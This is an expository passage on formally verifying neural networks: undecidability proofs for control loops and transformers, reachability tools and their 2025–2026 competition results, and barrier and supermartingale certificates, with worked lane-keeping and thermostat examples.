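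Networks with smooth units raise a different difficulty. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the one-pass question is decidable for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which compute 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), given mild assumptions about the numbers involved. For deeper networks, the proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials. In practice, engineers can avoid the issue by allowing a small margin δ. The algorithm then either proves that the network is safe or reports that it would be unsafe if every constraint were loosened by δ.

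### The same network in a loop

A controller reads the state of a process, chooses an input to it, and repeats this with the new state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for such loops when the controller is a neural network, even if the process only returns the network's output as the next state.

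Their proof uses the network to carry out one step of a two-counter machine. Three numbers describe the machine completely: the current line and the two counters, here called x and y. The network takes these three numbers as inputs and produces their next values. A short program shows how this works:

```
line 0: add 1 to x
line 1: if y = 0, go to line 0; otherwise go to line 2
line 2: stop
```

For this program, the network computes:

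```
a = max(0, 1 − line)
b = max(0, line) − 2·max(0, line − 1) + max(0, line − 2)
z = max(0, b − y)

new x    = x + a
new y    = y
new line = line + a + b − 2z
```

Here a is 1 on line 0 and otherwise 0, and b does the same for line 1. The value z is 1 only if the program is on line 1 and y is zero. These formulas use only weighted sums and ReLUs. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the loop produces:

| Step | Line | x | y |
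|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the forbidden states are those on line 2, this system is safe. The counter y is always zero, so the program always returns to line 0. But if line 1 tested x instead of y, the system would reach line 2 in two steps. Making that change in the network only requires changing which counter feeds into z.

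Schilling and Zimmermann give a recipe that works for any such program. They build a small component for each instruction and run all the components in parallel. Each component leaves the three numbers unchanged unless the program is on its line. The final layer adds the components' outputs and subtracts the surplus copies of each number, which is eight copies if there are nine instructions before "stop". A longer program makes the network wider but not deeper, so three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are always enough. The weights are whole numbers and there is only one starting state.

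The network reaches a forbidden state exactly when the program stops, so no algorithm can decide reachability for all such loops. The problem is decidable if the number of steps is fixed, because running the loop for 100 steps, for example, is equivalent to one pass through a network 100 times as deep.

An analyst who checks one step, then two, then three will eventually find a violation if there is one, but the search may go on forever if there is none. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that such a search works for a fairly broad class of processes, including some models of adaptive cruise control.

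For ordinary Petri nets, the analyst can search for a path to the forbidden state and, at the same time, for an invariant that rules it out. Guttenberg and colleagues recount Leroux's earlier proof that every unreachable marking has an inductive invariant that excludes it, written in a simple arithmetic that a computer can check, so one of the two searches must succeed. This method can't work for every network loop, because reachability for those loops is undecidable. Whatever checkable form of invariant engineers choose, some safe loops will have no invariant of that form.

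Other questions about a system's long-run behavior are undecidable too. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, considers whether a system settles at zero from every starting state, which is undecidable even if the process is linear and the controller is a ReLU network. Korda's method searches for a certificate of stability, but because the question is undecidable, there can be no formula for calculating in advance how large a certificate to look for.

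### What undecidability does not rule out

These results concern algorithms that must work for every system of a given kind. They don't imply that any particular controller is impossible to verify. The three-line program above, for example, is easy to verify because y never changes. Engineers can also accept a method that sometimes answers "don't know", as over-approximation does when it raises a false alarm.

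The proofs also rely on exact numbers with unlimited range or precision. In the example, x grows forever, which no physical quantity does. Limiting the range would not by itself make reachability decidable, because exact fractions between 0 and 1, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, can represent a counter of any size. A computer, however, stores each number with a fixed number of bits, so a controller with finitely many stored values has finitely many states. If the process it controls also has finitely many states, a search can decide reachability.

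Checking every state of a finite system may take too long to be practical. Three 32-bit numbers give 2⁹⁶ states, or about 8 × 10²⁸. At a billion states per second, checking them all would take about 2.5 trillion years. A very large finite problem can be as impossible to solve in practice as an undecidable one, though finite problems leave more room for shortcuts.

A time limit also restores decidability, and it may be a natural choice for short tasks. A parking manoeuvre ends within minutes, so proving it safe for five minutes could be enough. A time limit fits less well when an agency scores benefit claims, because that work has no set end point.

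### How many paths does a language model have?

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. With 50,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, the number of possible texts is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

There are 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of roughly 75 words. If the software chooses each token at random from the model's full range of probabilities, every token has a probability above zero, at least in exact arithmetic, so all of these texts are reachable, including any that a company would forbid. The claim "The model never writes this text" can therefore hold only if something outside the model blocks the text or if the software excludes unlikely tokens.

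Questions about how a model responds to text are more informative. Suppose a company uses a model to approve or reject outgoing emails. It might want to know whether the model would ever approve an email that contains an account number. Most complexity results concern a basic version of this question, which is whether there is any text the model accepts. These results apply to *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, in which each position in the text draws on information from other positions through a mechanism called *attention*.

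*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that the question is undecidable for a common theoretical model of transformers, even if the precision of the arithmetic grows only slowly with the length of the text. Limiting the text's length makes the question decidable, but NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is encoded. Fixing the precision also makes it decidable, but an algorithm may still need exponential time or more.

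*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) later showed undecidability in a much simpler design, a transformer with two attention layers and no information about word order. Its output depends only on how often each token occurs, but it can still check whether those counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it could accept a text exactly when the numbers of a's, b's and c's satisfy a² + b² = c², as they do in a text with three a's, four b's and five c's. To decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, an algorithm would have to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations.

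Fixed precision is closer to real hardware. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, like covering in Petri nets. The reason is related, since a small transformer can check a count that runs up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The shortest text it accepts can be at least that long. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens, far too long for testing to find. Deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts, which a company might want to know after retraining its email filter, is equally hard.

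These transformers are built to be hard to verify, and it is unclear whether training ever produces anything like them. Real models also accept only a limited length of text. Still, the results suggest that fixed precision alone won't make verification easy.

### Language models that read their own output

The transformer described so far reads a text once and gives an answer. When a language model writes, it adds each new token to its input and reads everything again. The intermediate working it writes is called *chain of thought*, and it has much the same effect as putting a controller in a loop.

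According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), almost all known results on transformers without chain of thought show that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can imitate them. With unlimited chain of thought, transformers can carry out any computation. Until recently, proofs of this relied on an idealised kind of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax attention, the smoother kind that real models use.

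The proof again simulates counter machines. The text written so far is the machine's memory, and the transformer recovers the value of each counter by counting tokens. So no algorithm can decide, for every transformer of this kind, whether it will ever write a given token. If that token triggers a forbidden action, whether the action is reachable is also undecidable.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the construction takes exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates and needs precision that grows with the machine's running time. A deployed model has fixed precision and a limited context, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But an agent that can save notes to files and read them later has memory beyond its context, so a verifier would need to include those files in the state.

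*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that even a language model with random weights can carry out any computation by repeatedly reading its own output, so the verification problem doesn't come from training. Better training may make bad behaviour less likely, but it doesn't make the general verification problem easier.

Positive results are scarce. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few works on verifying transformers and says that general decidability results "have yet to be explored". Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode very large counters, since their hardness proof depends on such counters. They have already found that the problem's complexity drops somewhat, from exponential space to nondeterministic exponential time, if each position attends only to earlier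 positions and always selects the first of any that tie for the highest score.

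## How are the reachable states of a neural-network controller computed?

No algorithm can decide reachability for every neural-network control loop that runs forever, but engineers can often decide it for one controller over a few seconds of operation. They use a method from hybrid systems called *set propagation*, in which a program takes a set of states and computes another set containing every state they could lead to.

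Suppose a network steers a drone and chooses new motor settings every tenth of a second. The program goes through these steps:

1. Take the set of all allowed starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set.
3. Push the set through the equations of motion for a tenth of a second, allowing any output within the bounds. The result has to cover every moment in between, because the drone could hit something between two decisions.
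4. Test whether the new set overlaps the forbidden set.
5. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new set, and stop at the time limit.

Every calculation here is an over-approximation, so if the computed states never overlap the forbidden set, the drone is safe for the whole period. If they do overlap, the program can tighten its bounds and try again, or search for a real run that enters the forbidden set. Its final result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

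### A loop with two neurons

Let x be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative numbers to the left. At each step

x′ = x + u + w

where u is the controller's correction and w is a push from the wind, between −0.1 and 0.1. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons, a and b:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
u = −0.2a + 0.2b
```

If x is positive, b is zero, and if x is negative, a is zero. In both cases u = −0.2x, so the controller always corrects a fifth of the error. The vehicle starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must never be more than 1 metre from the centre.

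The simplest analysis keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. At the start, a and b both lie between 0 and 0.5, so u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding the largest values of x, u and w gives the furthest the vehicle could be to the right:

```
step 1:  0.5  + 0.1   + 0.1 = 0.7
step 2:  0.7  + 0.14  + 0.1 = 0.94
step 3:  0.94 + 0.188 + 0.1 = 1.228
```

The third bound exceeds the limit and raises a false alarm. The correction is +0.1 only when the vehicle is at −0.5. At 0.5 the correction is −0.1, so even the strongest wind leaves the vehicle at 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, no further out than it started. The interval calculation fails because it doesn't track how u depends on x, so it allows a correction in the wrong direction.

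### Straight lines around a ReLU

An analyst can keep most of that connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between −r and r, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (z + r)/2

The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's graph. The lower line passes through the graph's corner at zero, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. If z can't change sign, no lines are necessary because the output is exactly z or exactly zero.

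In the vehicle's network, a pushes left and b pushes right. To bound the furthest position to the right, the analyst therefore uses the lower line for a and the upper line for b:

x + u ≤ x − 0.2αx + 0.2(r − x)/2 = (0.9 − 0.2α)x + 0.1r

The right-hand side is largest at x = r, where it equals (1 − 0.2α)r. With the wind added, and the same argument for the left side, the bound after each step is

new r = (1 − 0.2α)r + 0.1

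| Method | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.228 | grows ever faster |
| Lines with α = 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | passes 1 at step 6 |
| Lines with α = ½ | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.595 | 0.636 | approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| Lines with α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | stays at 0.5 |

The slope determines whether the analysis raises a false alarm or gives the exact answer. In a network with thousands of neurons, no single slope works well for every neuron. Several leading tools use a method called α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training tunes a network's weights.

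With α = 1, each step leads back to the set it started from, which proves the vehicle safe for unlimited time. Most calculations don't return to their starting set, so their results apply only to the steps computed.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

With several variables, the shape used to enclose the states matters too. The simplest is a box, with one interval for each variable. Boxes take little computation but fit badly when the dynamics rotate the set. Suppose the states fill an upright square and the dynamics rotate it by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the program draws a new box around the previous one at every step, the box is 16 times too wide after one full turn of eight steps, although the true set is back where it began.

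A *zonotope* avoids this. It consists of all points

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₖgₖ

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed directions and each e is any number between −1 and 1. A zonotope rotates without error. It also records which quantities vary together. At the start of the lane example, x = 0.5e and u = −0.1e with the same e, so x + u = 0.4e and the correction has the right sign. Each unsettled ReLU adds another direction to account for the gap between its lines. After many steps there are too many directions, and the program has to merge some of them and accept a looser set.

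Zonotopes have flat sides, but equations of motion often contain sines and products that bend the set. A *Taylor model* consists of a polynomial plus an interval for the error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example,

sin x = x − x³/6 ± 0.00027

Suppose we need to bound sin x − x. Bounding the two terms separately gives about ±0.98. With the Taylor model, the x's cancel and the bound is about ±0.021, close to the true maximum of 0.0206. Adding terms to the Taylor model tightens the bound but slows the calculation.

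### Splitting the set

A program can also split the set and bound each piece separately, as in the thermostat example. If the analyst of the lane example uses plain intervals on pieces of width d, the rightmost piece contains positions from r − d to r. The correction there is at most −0.2(r − d), so

new r = 0.8r + 0.2d + 0.1

A single piece of width 1 gives a bound of 0.7 after the first step, and ten pieces give 0.52. With pieces no wider than 0.1, the bound never exceeds 0.6. The program can also split on a neuron by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. In this network, splitting on the sign of x determines whether each of the two neurons is on or off, which makes the linear bounds exact.

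Splitting each variable into ten pieces produces ten sets for one variable and 10¹² for twelve, so tools split only the variables or neurons that matter most.

### The tools

Researchers compare such programs every year in a friendly competition at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the four that took part in 2026:

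- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, whose coefficients can multiply one another so that the sets can curve.
- CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the motion. It splits the starting set and analyses the pieces in parallel.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion. One of its developers, Christian Schilling, also co-wrote the proof that the general problem is undecidable.
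- immrax, from Georgia Tech, builds a larger system whose variables are the bounds themselves, so that simulating one path of it bounds every path of the original.

CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it repeats the run using sets, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors and so can't prove the violation.

Two earlier tools handle the network differently. Verisig represents each sigmoid neuron with a differential equation. For a neuron with input z, the function s = 1/(1 + e^(−zt)) satisfies ds/dt = z·s(1 − s) and moves from ½ at t = 0 to the sigmoid of z at t = 1. The neuron is therefore equivalent to a continuous system running for one unit of time, so a tool for hybrid systems can analyse the network together with the process it controls. POLAR-Express carries Taylor models through every layer, replacing each neuron's activation function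 with a polynomial and an error interval.

### What the tools verified in 2026

The competition had 12 benchmarks with at most 12 state variables each. Each controller has at most 1,000 neurons in at most five hidden layers, and typical layers have between 20 and 256 neurons. The time limits range from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The starting gap is anywhere from 79 to 100 metres. All four tools took at most a few seconds to prove the controller safe for the next five seconds of driving. Other benchmarks were much harder. The table gives each proof time in seconds, with a dash where a tool reported no result.

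| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | not verified | – |
| Robot navigation, trained on sets | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
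| Cart-pole | 227, from a smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

(CROWN-Reach's table calls its last task "balancing", which appears to be the cart-pole.)

No tool is best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, but its analysis of the double pendulum was inconclusive. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

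The cart-pole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, so the analysis must repeat the control loop 500 times, compared with 50 for cruise control. Each repetition adds a little error. CORA succeeded only after each of the four starting ranges was reduced to 40% of its original size, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

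In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches another craft:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The starting set may also contribute. At its nearest corner, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. That margin is less than 2%, so even slightly loose bounds show a possible violation. JuliaReach did prove that the spacecraft stays within the limit when its starting velocities are half as large.

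### Results that depend on the model

The verification result can depend on assumptions about the controller's environment. In the aircraft-collision benchmark, one aircraft is descending towards another that is 129 to 133 feet below it, and they must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Every second, a network issues advice such as "do not descend", and the pilot can usually follow it with any of three permitted accelerations, so there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices.

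The requirement covers every choice a pilot could make, but the tools checked only a pilot who always picks the middle option and one who always picks the option that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach both found that at an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the first pilot stays safe and the second doesn't. At 19.5 feet per second both pilots stay safe, but this doesn't prove that every pilot would.

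At 25.5 feet per second, the tools found violations even with the first pilot, but the network may not have caused them. From 129 feet, a pilot who immediately pulls up as hard as the model ever allows is still only 99.5 feet above the other aircraft after two seconds. No advice could prevent that violation, so the engineers would have to exclude that starting state.

The result also depends on how a tool models the controller's timing. Most tools assume that the controller reads the state at intervals and holds its output in between, but immrax assumes that it responds continuously. With continuous responses, the controller for a single pendulum violates its requirement, although the other three tools verified the same network with the usual timing.

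### Progress since 2025

The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools, including the four that returned in 2026. Those four verified, falsified and left open essentially the same cases in both years.

The main change was in JuliaReach's speed. After its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40, although a few other tasks became slower. CORA needed 423 seconds for the ordinary navigation controller in 2025 and 412 in 2026. A year of work thus made some proofs faster, but the tools still could not solve the hardest benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and richer dynamics in future, so the list of solved cases may understate what the tools could do on different problems.

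### Training a network to be easier to verify

The largest gain in the table came from changing the controller. The two navigation networks both steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal, and both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. The other learned by a method that replaces each state with a small set of states and adjusts the weights using the whole set of resulting outputs.

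CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first. CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster and needed 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach and immrax reported proofs only for the second network. All four tools had better results on the second network, but they tested only one pair of controllers, so the gain could be quite different for others.

The lane example helps explain how two networks that do the same job can differ so much. This one-neuron controller also computes u = −0.2x whenever x is at least −1:

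u = 0.2 − 0.2·max(0, x + 1)

For positions between −0.5 and 0.5, the neuron's input is always positive, so the neuron never switches off. The analysis therefore needs no sloping lines and is exact from the start. The two-neuron controller behaves identically but is harder to analyse because each of its neurons could be on or off.

A program called Relusplitter uses the same effect to create harder tests for verifiers. It rewrites a network so that more of its neurons could be either on or off, without changing what the network computes.

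Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for image classifiers trained to be provably robust, meaning that small changes to the pixels can be proven not to change the answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one such network classified 83.5% of images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. Training against changes four times as large reduced accuracy to 57.2% and provable robustness to 35.5%.

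A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove it robust on only 60.3% of images. The lower figure may be due to the verifier running out of time, which happened in 14.3% of cases, up from 6.6%. That increase is larger than the drop in proofs, so the wider network could be just as robust as the first, or more so.

### How large a network can be checked in one pass?

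VNN-COMP, the competition where these figures come from, tests networks outside a control loop. Each problem specifies a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The leading tools compute linear bounds on graphics processors, and when these are inconclusive they split the inputs or the neurons and try again. In 2025 the competition evaluated seven tools on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and in 2026 it grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

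ACAS Xu, the best-known benchmark for one-pass verification, consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In the original study, proofs took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the network's properties. Each property concerns small changes to a single photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, so together they cover a tiny fraction of the images the network could receive.

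A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition also included two vision transformers, which have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and use the attention mechanism found in language models. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as verified, but this is hard to cross-check. The benchmark's designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, had removed the cases where they could find counterexamples, so a faulty program that always answered "verified" would probably have got the same score. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

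Verifiers are software and can have faults. Ladner and colleagues penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, had no penalties on the main benchmarks, even though two people built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users need not trust the verifier.

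### The distance to language models

The docking controller has about 68,000 parameters. Kimi K2, an openly released language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 15 million times as many as the controller and 7,000 times as many as VGG16. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, but that is still more than 200 times VGG16's total.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. It uses the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an old and small language model. The researchers multiply their method's bounds by a safety factor and test on samples whether the result is large enough, so the bounds are not proven. With a factor of 2, they found no errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. At one level of change to the input, the method certified 40% of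 GPT-2's predictions with a factor of 2 and 54% with a factor of 1.5.

This covers one token, and a page of text takes hundreds. A vehicle's possible positions form a connected region that a program can enclose, but there is nothing useful between a model writing "yes" and writing "no", so the analysis has to follow each continuation separately. The pilot's choices in the collision benchmark are handled the same way, but a model has thousands of options at each step.

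These obstacles come from scale, and better algorithms, faster hardware and networks that are easier to verify can all reduce them. The time needed to verify the ACAS Xu networks fell from days to minutes in under a decade.

Every ARCH benchmark comes with a complete formula for how the state changes, but nobody has such a formula for how a customer will answer an email or how loan applicants will respond to a refusal. Faster verifiers would not provide one. An analyst can allow every possible reply, which is enough for some requirements. For example, the block in the office's mail program works whatever people write. But if the requirement is that a customer must never be misled, the possible reactions include those of customers who misunderstand everything, so the analysis will always raise an alarm.

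The remaining obstacle is defining the forbidden set. For a vehicle it is a range of positions, but for text researchers usually have to use a substitute. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are human, or asks a medical question. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing the results. The property to verify is that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

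Two tools solved all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and finding violations of the other 662. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. The problems also only approximate what the designers wanted to know, because a violation may be at a point in the box that corresponds to no real sentence, and a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box.

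## How can a system be proved safe for unlimited time?

The ARCH benchmarks last at most 40 seconds, but a car has to avoid collisions however long the trip takes. An inductive invariant can prove that it does, while adding more steps to the calculation can't. For a control loop, the invariant is a set of states that includes every starting state and no forbidden state, and every step from a state in the set ends in the set.

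The lane-keeping vehicle has such a set. Its two neurons always produce the correction u = −0.2x, so its next position is

x′ = 0.8x + w

with the wind w between −0.1 and 0.1. If |x| is at most 0.5, then |x′| is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The vehicle starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and no step takes it further out, so it never passes the 1-metre limit. The argument has the same form as the one for the reviewers' office, where O − K always equals 1.

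Any set |x| ≤ r with r of at least 0.5 also works, because 0.8r + 0.1 is then at most r and the vehicle can't leave the set. A larger set helps when the analysis of the network is imprecise. Straight-line bounds with slope ½ give 0.9r + 0.1 for the next position, which is too loose to confirm the set with r = 0.5 but confirms the one with r = 1. Plain intervals give 1.2r + 0.1, which is always more than r, so they can't confirm any set of this form, even though the vehicle is safe.

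### Barrier certificates

With more variables, it is hard to guess a suitable set. A *barrier certificate* describes the set by means of a function B that assigns a number to each state. The set consists of the states where B is zero or less. For a system that moves in steps, the conditions are:

```
B(x) ≤ 0         for every starting state x
B(x) > 0         for every forbidden state x
B(next x) ≤ 0    whenever B(x) ≤ 0
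```

The first condition puts the starting states inside the set, the second keeps the forbidden states out, and the third prevents any step from crossing the boundary. For the lane example, B(x) = |x| − 0.5 meets all three conditions.

A common, stricter version of the third condition requires that B never increase. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the conventional definition. The function |x| − 0.5 fails it because a harmless gust that moves the vehicle from 0 to 0.1 raises B from −0.5 to −0.4. A flatter function, max(0, |x| − 0.5), passes.

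In continuous time there is no next step, so the third condition concerns the rate at which B changes:

dB/dt = Σ (∂B/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dt)

B must be decreasing over time wherever it equals zero, so that a state on the boundary always moves back inside. In the thermostat example, the room's temperature T starts at 60 degrees, must not exceed 71, and follows dT/dt = 0.2(70 − T) while the heater is on. With B(T) = T − 70.5, the boundary is at 70.5 degrees, where B changes at a rate of 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. The room therefore never gets hotter than 70.5 degrees, even if the heater stays on forever.

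A rate of zero at the boundary would not be enough. If x grows at a constant rate of 1 and B(x) = x³, then B changes at a rate of 3x², which is zero at the boundary x = 0, yet x still crosses it.

### Systems with chance

Some disturbances have no firm limit, only a probability. For these systems, a certificate can bound the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state. It is a function V with three properties:

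```
V(x) ≥ 0                     for every state x
V(x) ≥ 1                     for every forbidden state x
average of V(next x) ≤ V(x)  for every acceptable state x
```

A random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is a *supermartingale*. The bound that follows is

chance of ever reaching a forbidden state ≤ V(starting state)

This follows from averaging V over a huge number of runs from the same starting state, with each run frozen when it reaches a forbidden state. The average never rises, so it never exceeds its starting value. V is at least 1 in each failed run and at least 0 in the others, so the share of failed runs can't exceed the average. That share therefore never exceeds the starting value, however many steps have passed.

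Suppose a bank's reserve rises by one unit in 60% of months and falls by one unit in the other 40%, and the bank fails if the reserve reaches zero. For a reserve of r, let V = (2/3)ʳ. The average value a month later is

0.6 × (2/3)ʳ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ʳ⁻¹ = (2/3)ʳ

so V meets the condition exactly. A bank that starts with ten units has at most a (2/3)¹⁰ chance of ever failing, or about 1.7%.

The bank's monthly risk shrinks as its reserve grows. If the risk stays constant, no useful certificate exists for unlimited time. Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance of a gust that blows the lane vehicle 2 metres sideways. A violation is then certain to happen eventually, so V has to be at least 1 at the start. An engineer can still get a bound for a limited time by letting the average of V rise by up to c per step, which adds cN to the bound after N steps. If V is 0 within half a metre of the centre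 and 1 elsewhere, c is 0.001, so the chance of a violation within 100 steps is at most 10% (the exact figure is about 9.5%).

### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

Engineers used to look for certificates mainly among polynomials, which limited them to systems with polynomial equations. Many now train a neural network to serve as B. The usual procedure, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, is a loop:

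1. Sample some states and calculate where the system goes from each.
2. Train the network to satisfy the conditions at those states.
3. Use a solver to search the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls this pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on a wide range of problems. The proof depends only on step 3, so unreliable training cannot invalidate it, but the loop is not guaranteed to end.

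Wooding and colleagues applied it to a system with two state variables, using a network with four hidden neurons and 1,000 sampled states. The solver rejected the first candidate, so they added 20 states near the violation and retrained. The second candidate passed. They had also derived the system's equations from a single run of seven steps. This was possible because the data contained no noise and they supplied a list of six terms that included every term in the true equations.

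The theorem assumes that the system never leaves the region the solver searched, here a square where both variables lie between −2 and 2. The example violates this assumption, because a run that starts at (1.5, −1), a corner of the starting region, leaves the square after about a second. That run keeps moving away from the forbidden states, but the certificate doesn't prove this.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues merged training and verification in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026). Their program passes whole sets of states through the network during training and calculates an error that can reach zero only if every condition holds throughout each set, so an error of zero is itself the proof. They tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine variables, training ten networks from random starting weights for each system.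 Every attempt succeeded, in an average of 0.5 to 19 seconds depending on the system.

FOSSIL, an established tool that uses the counterexample loop, succeeded in only 70% of attempts on a system with six variables and 80% on one with eight. But it was faster on four of the 13 systems, and took 0.1 seconds on the one that took the new method 19 seconds. The new method's perfect success rate also depended on choosing suitable settings. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried 12 combinations of network and settings on that system, eight never produced a certificate and the best succeeded in 90% of attempts. The system has only two variables, whereas one with nine took about a second, so the number of variables doesn't reliably predict difficulty. None of the 13 systems contains a neural controller.

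### Checking certificates that researchers have already trained

A trained network can look like a certificate without being one. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, checked 24 candidates for four systems and proved that seven were invalid. Some of their results were:

| State variables | Hidden neurons | Time | Result |
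|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 seconds | valid |
| 2 | 96 + 96 | 13 minutes | invalid |
| 4 | 8 + 8 | 8 seconds | valid |
| 4 | 24 + 24 | 6.3 hours | invalid |
| 6 | 8 + 8 | 6 minutes | valid |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 8.6 hours | invalid |

In six dimensions, increasing the number of neurons from 16 to 24 increased the checking time from minutes to most of a working day. The time rises because Ren and colleagues have to examine every combination of active neurons that occurs along the boundary of the set, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

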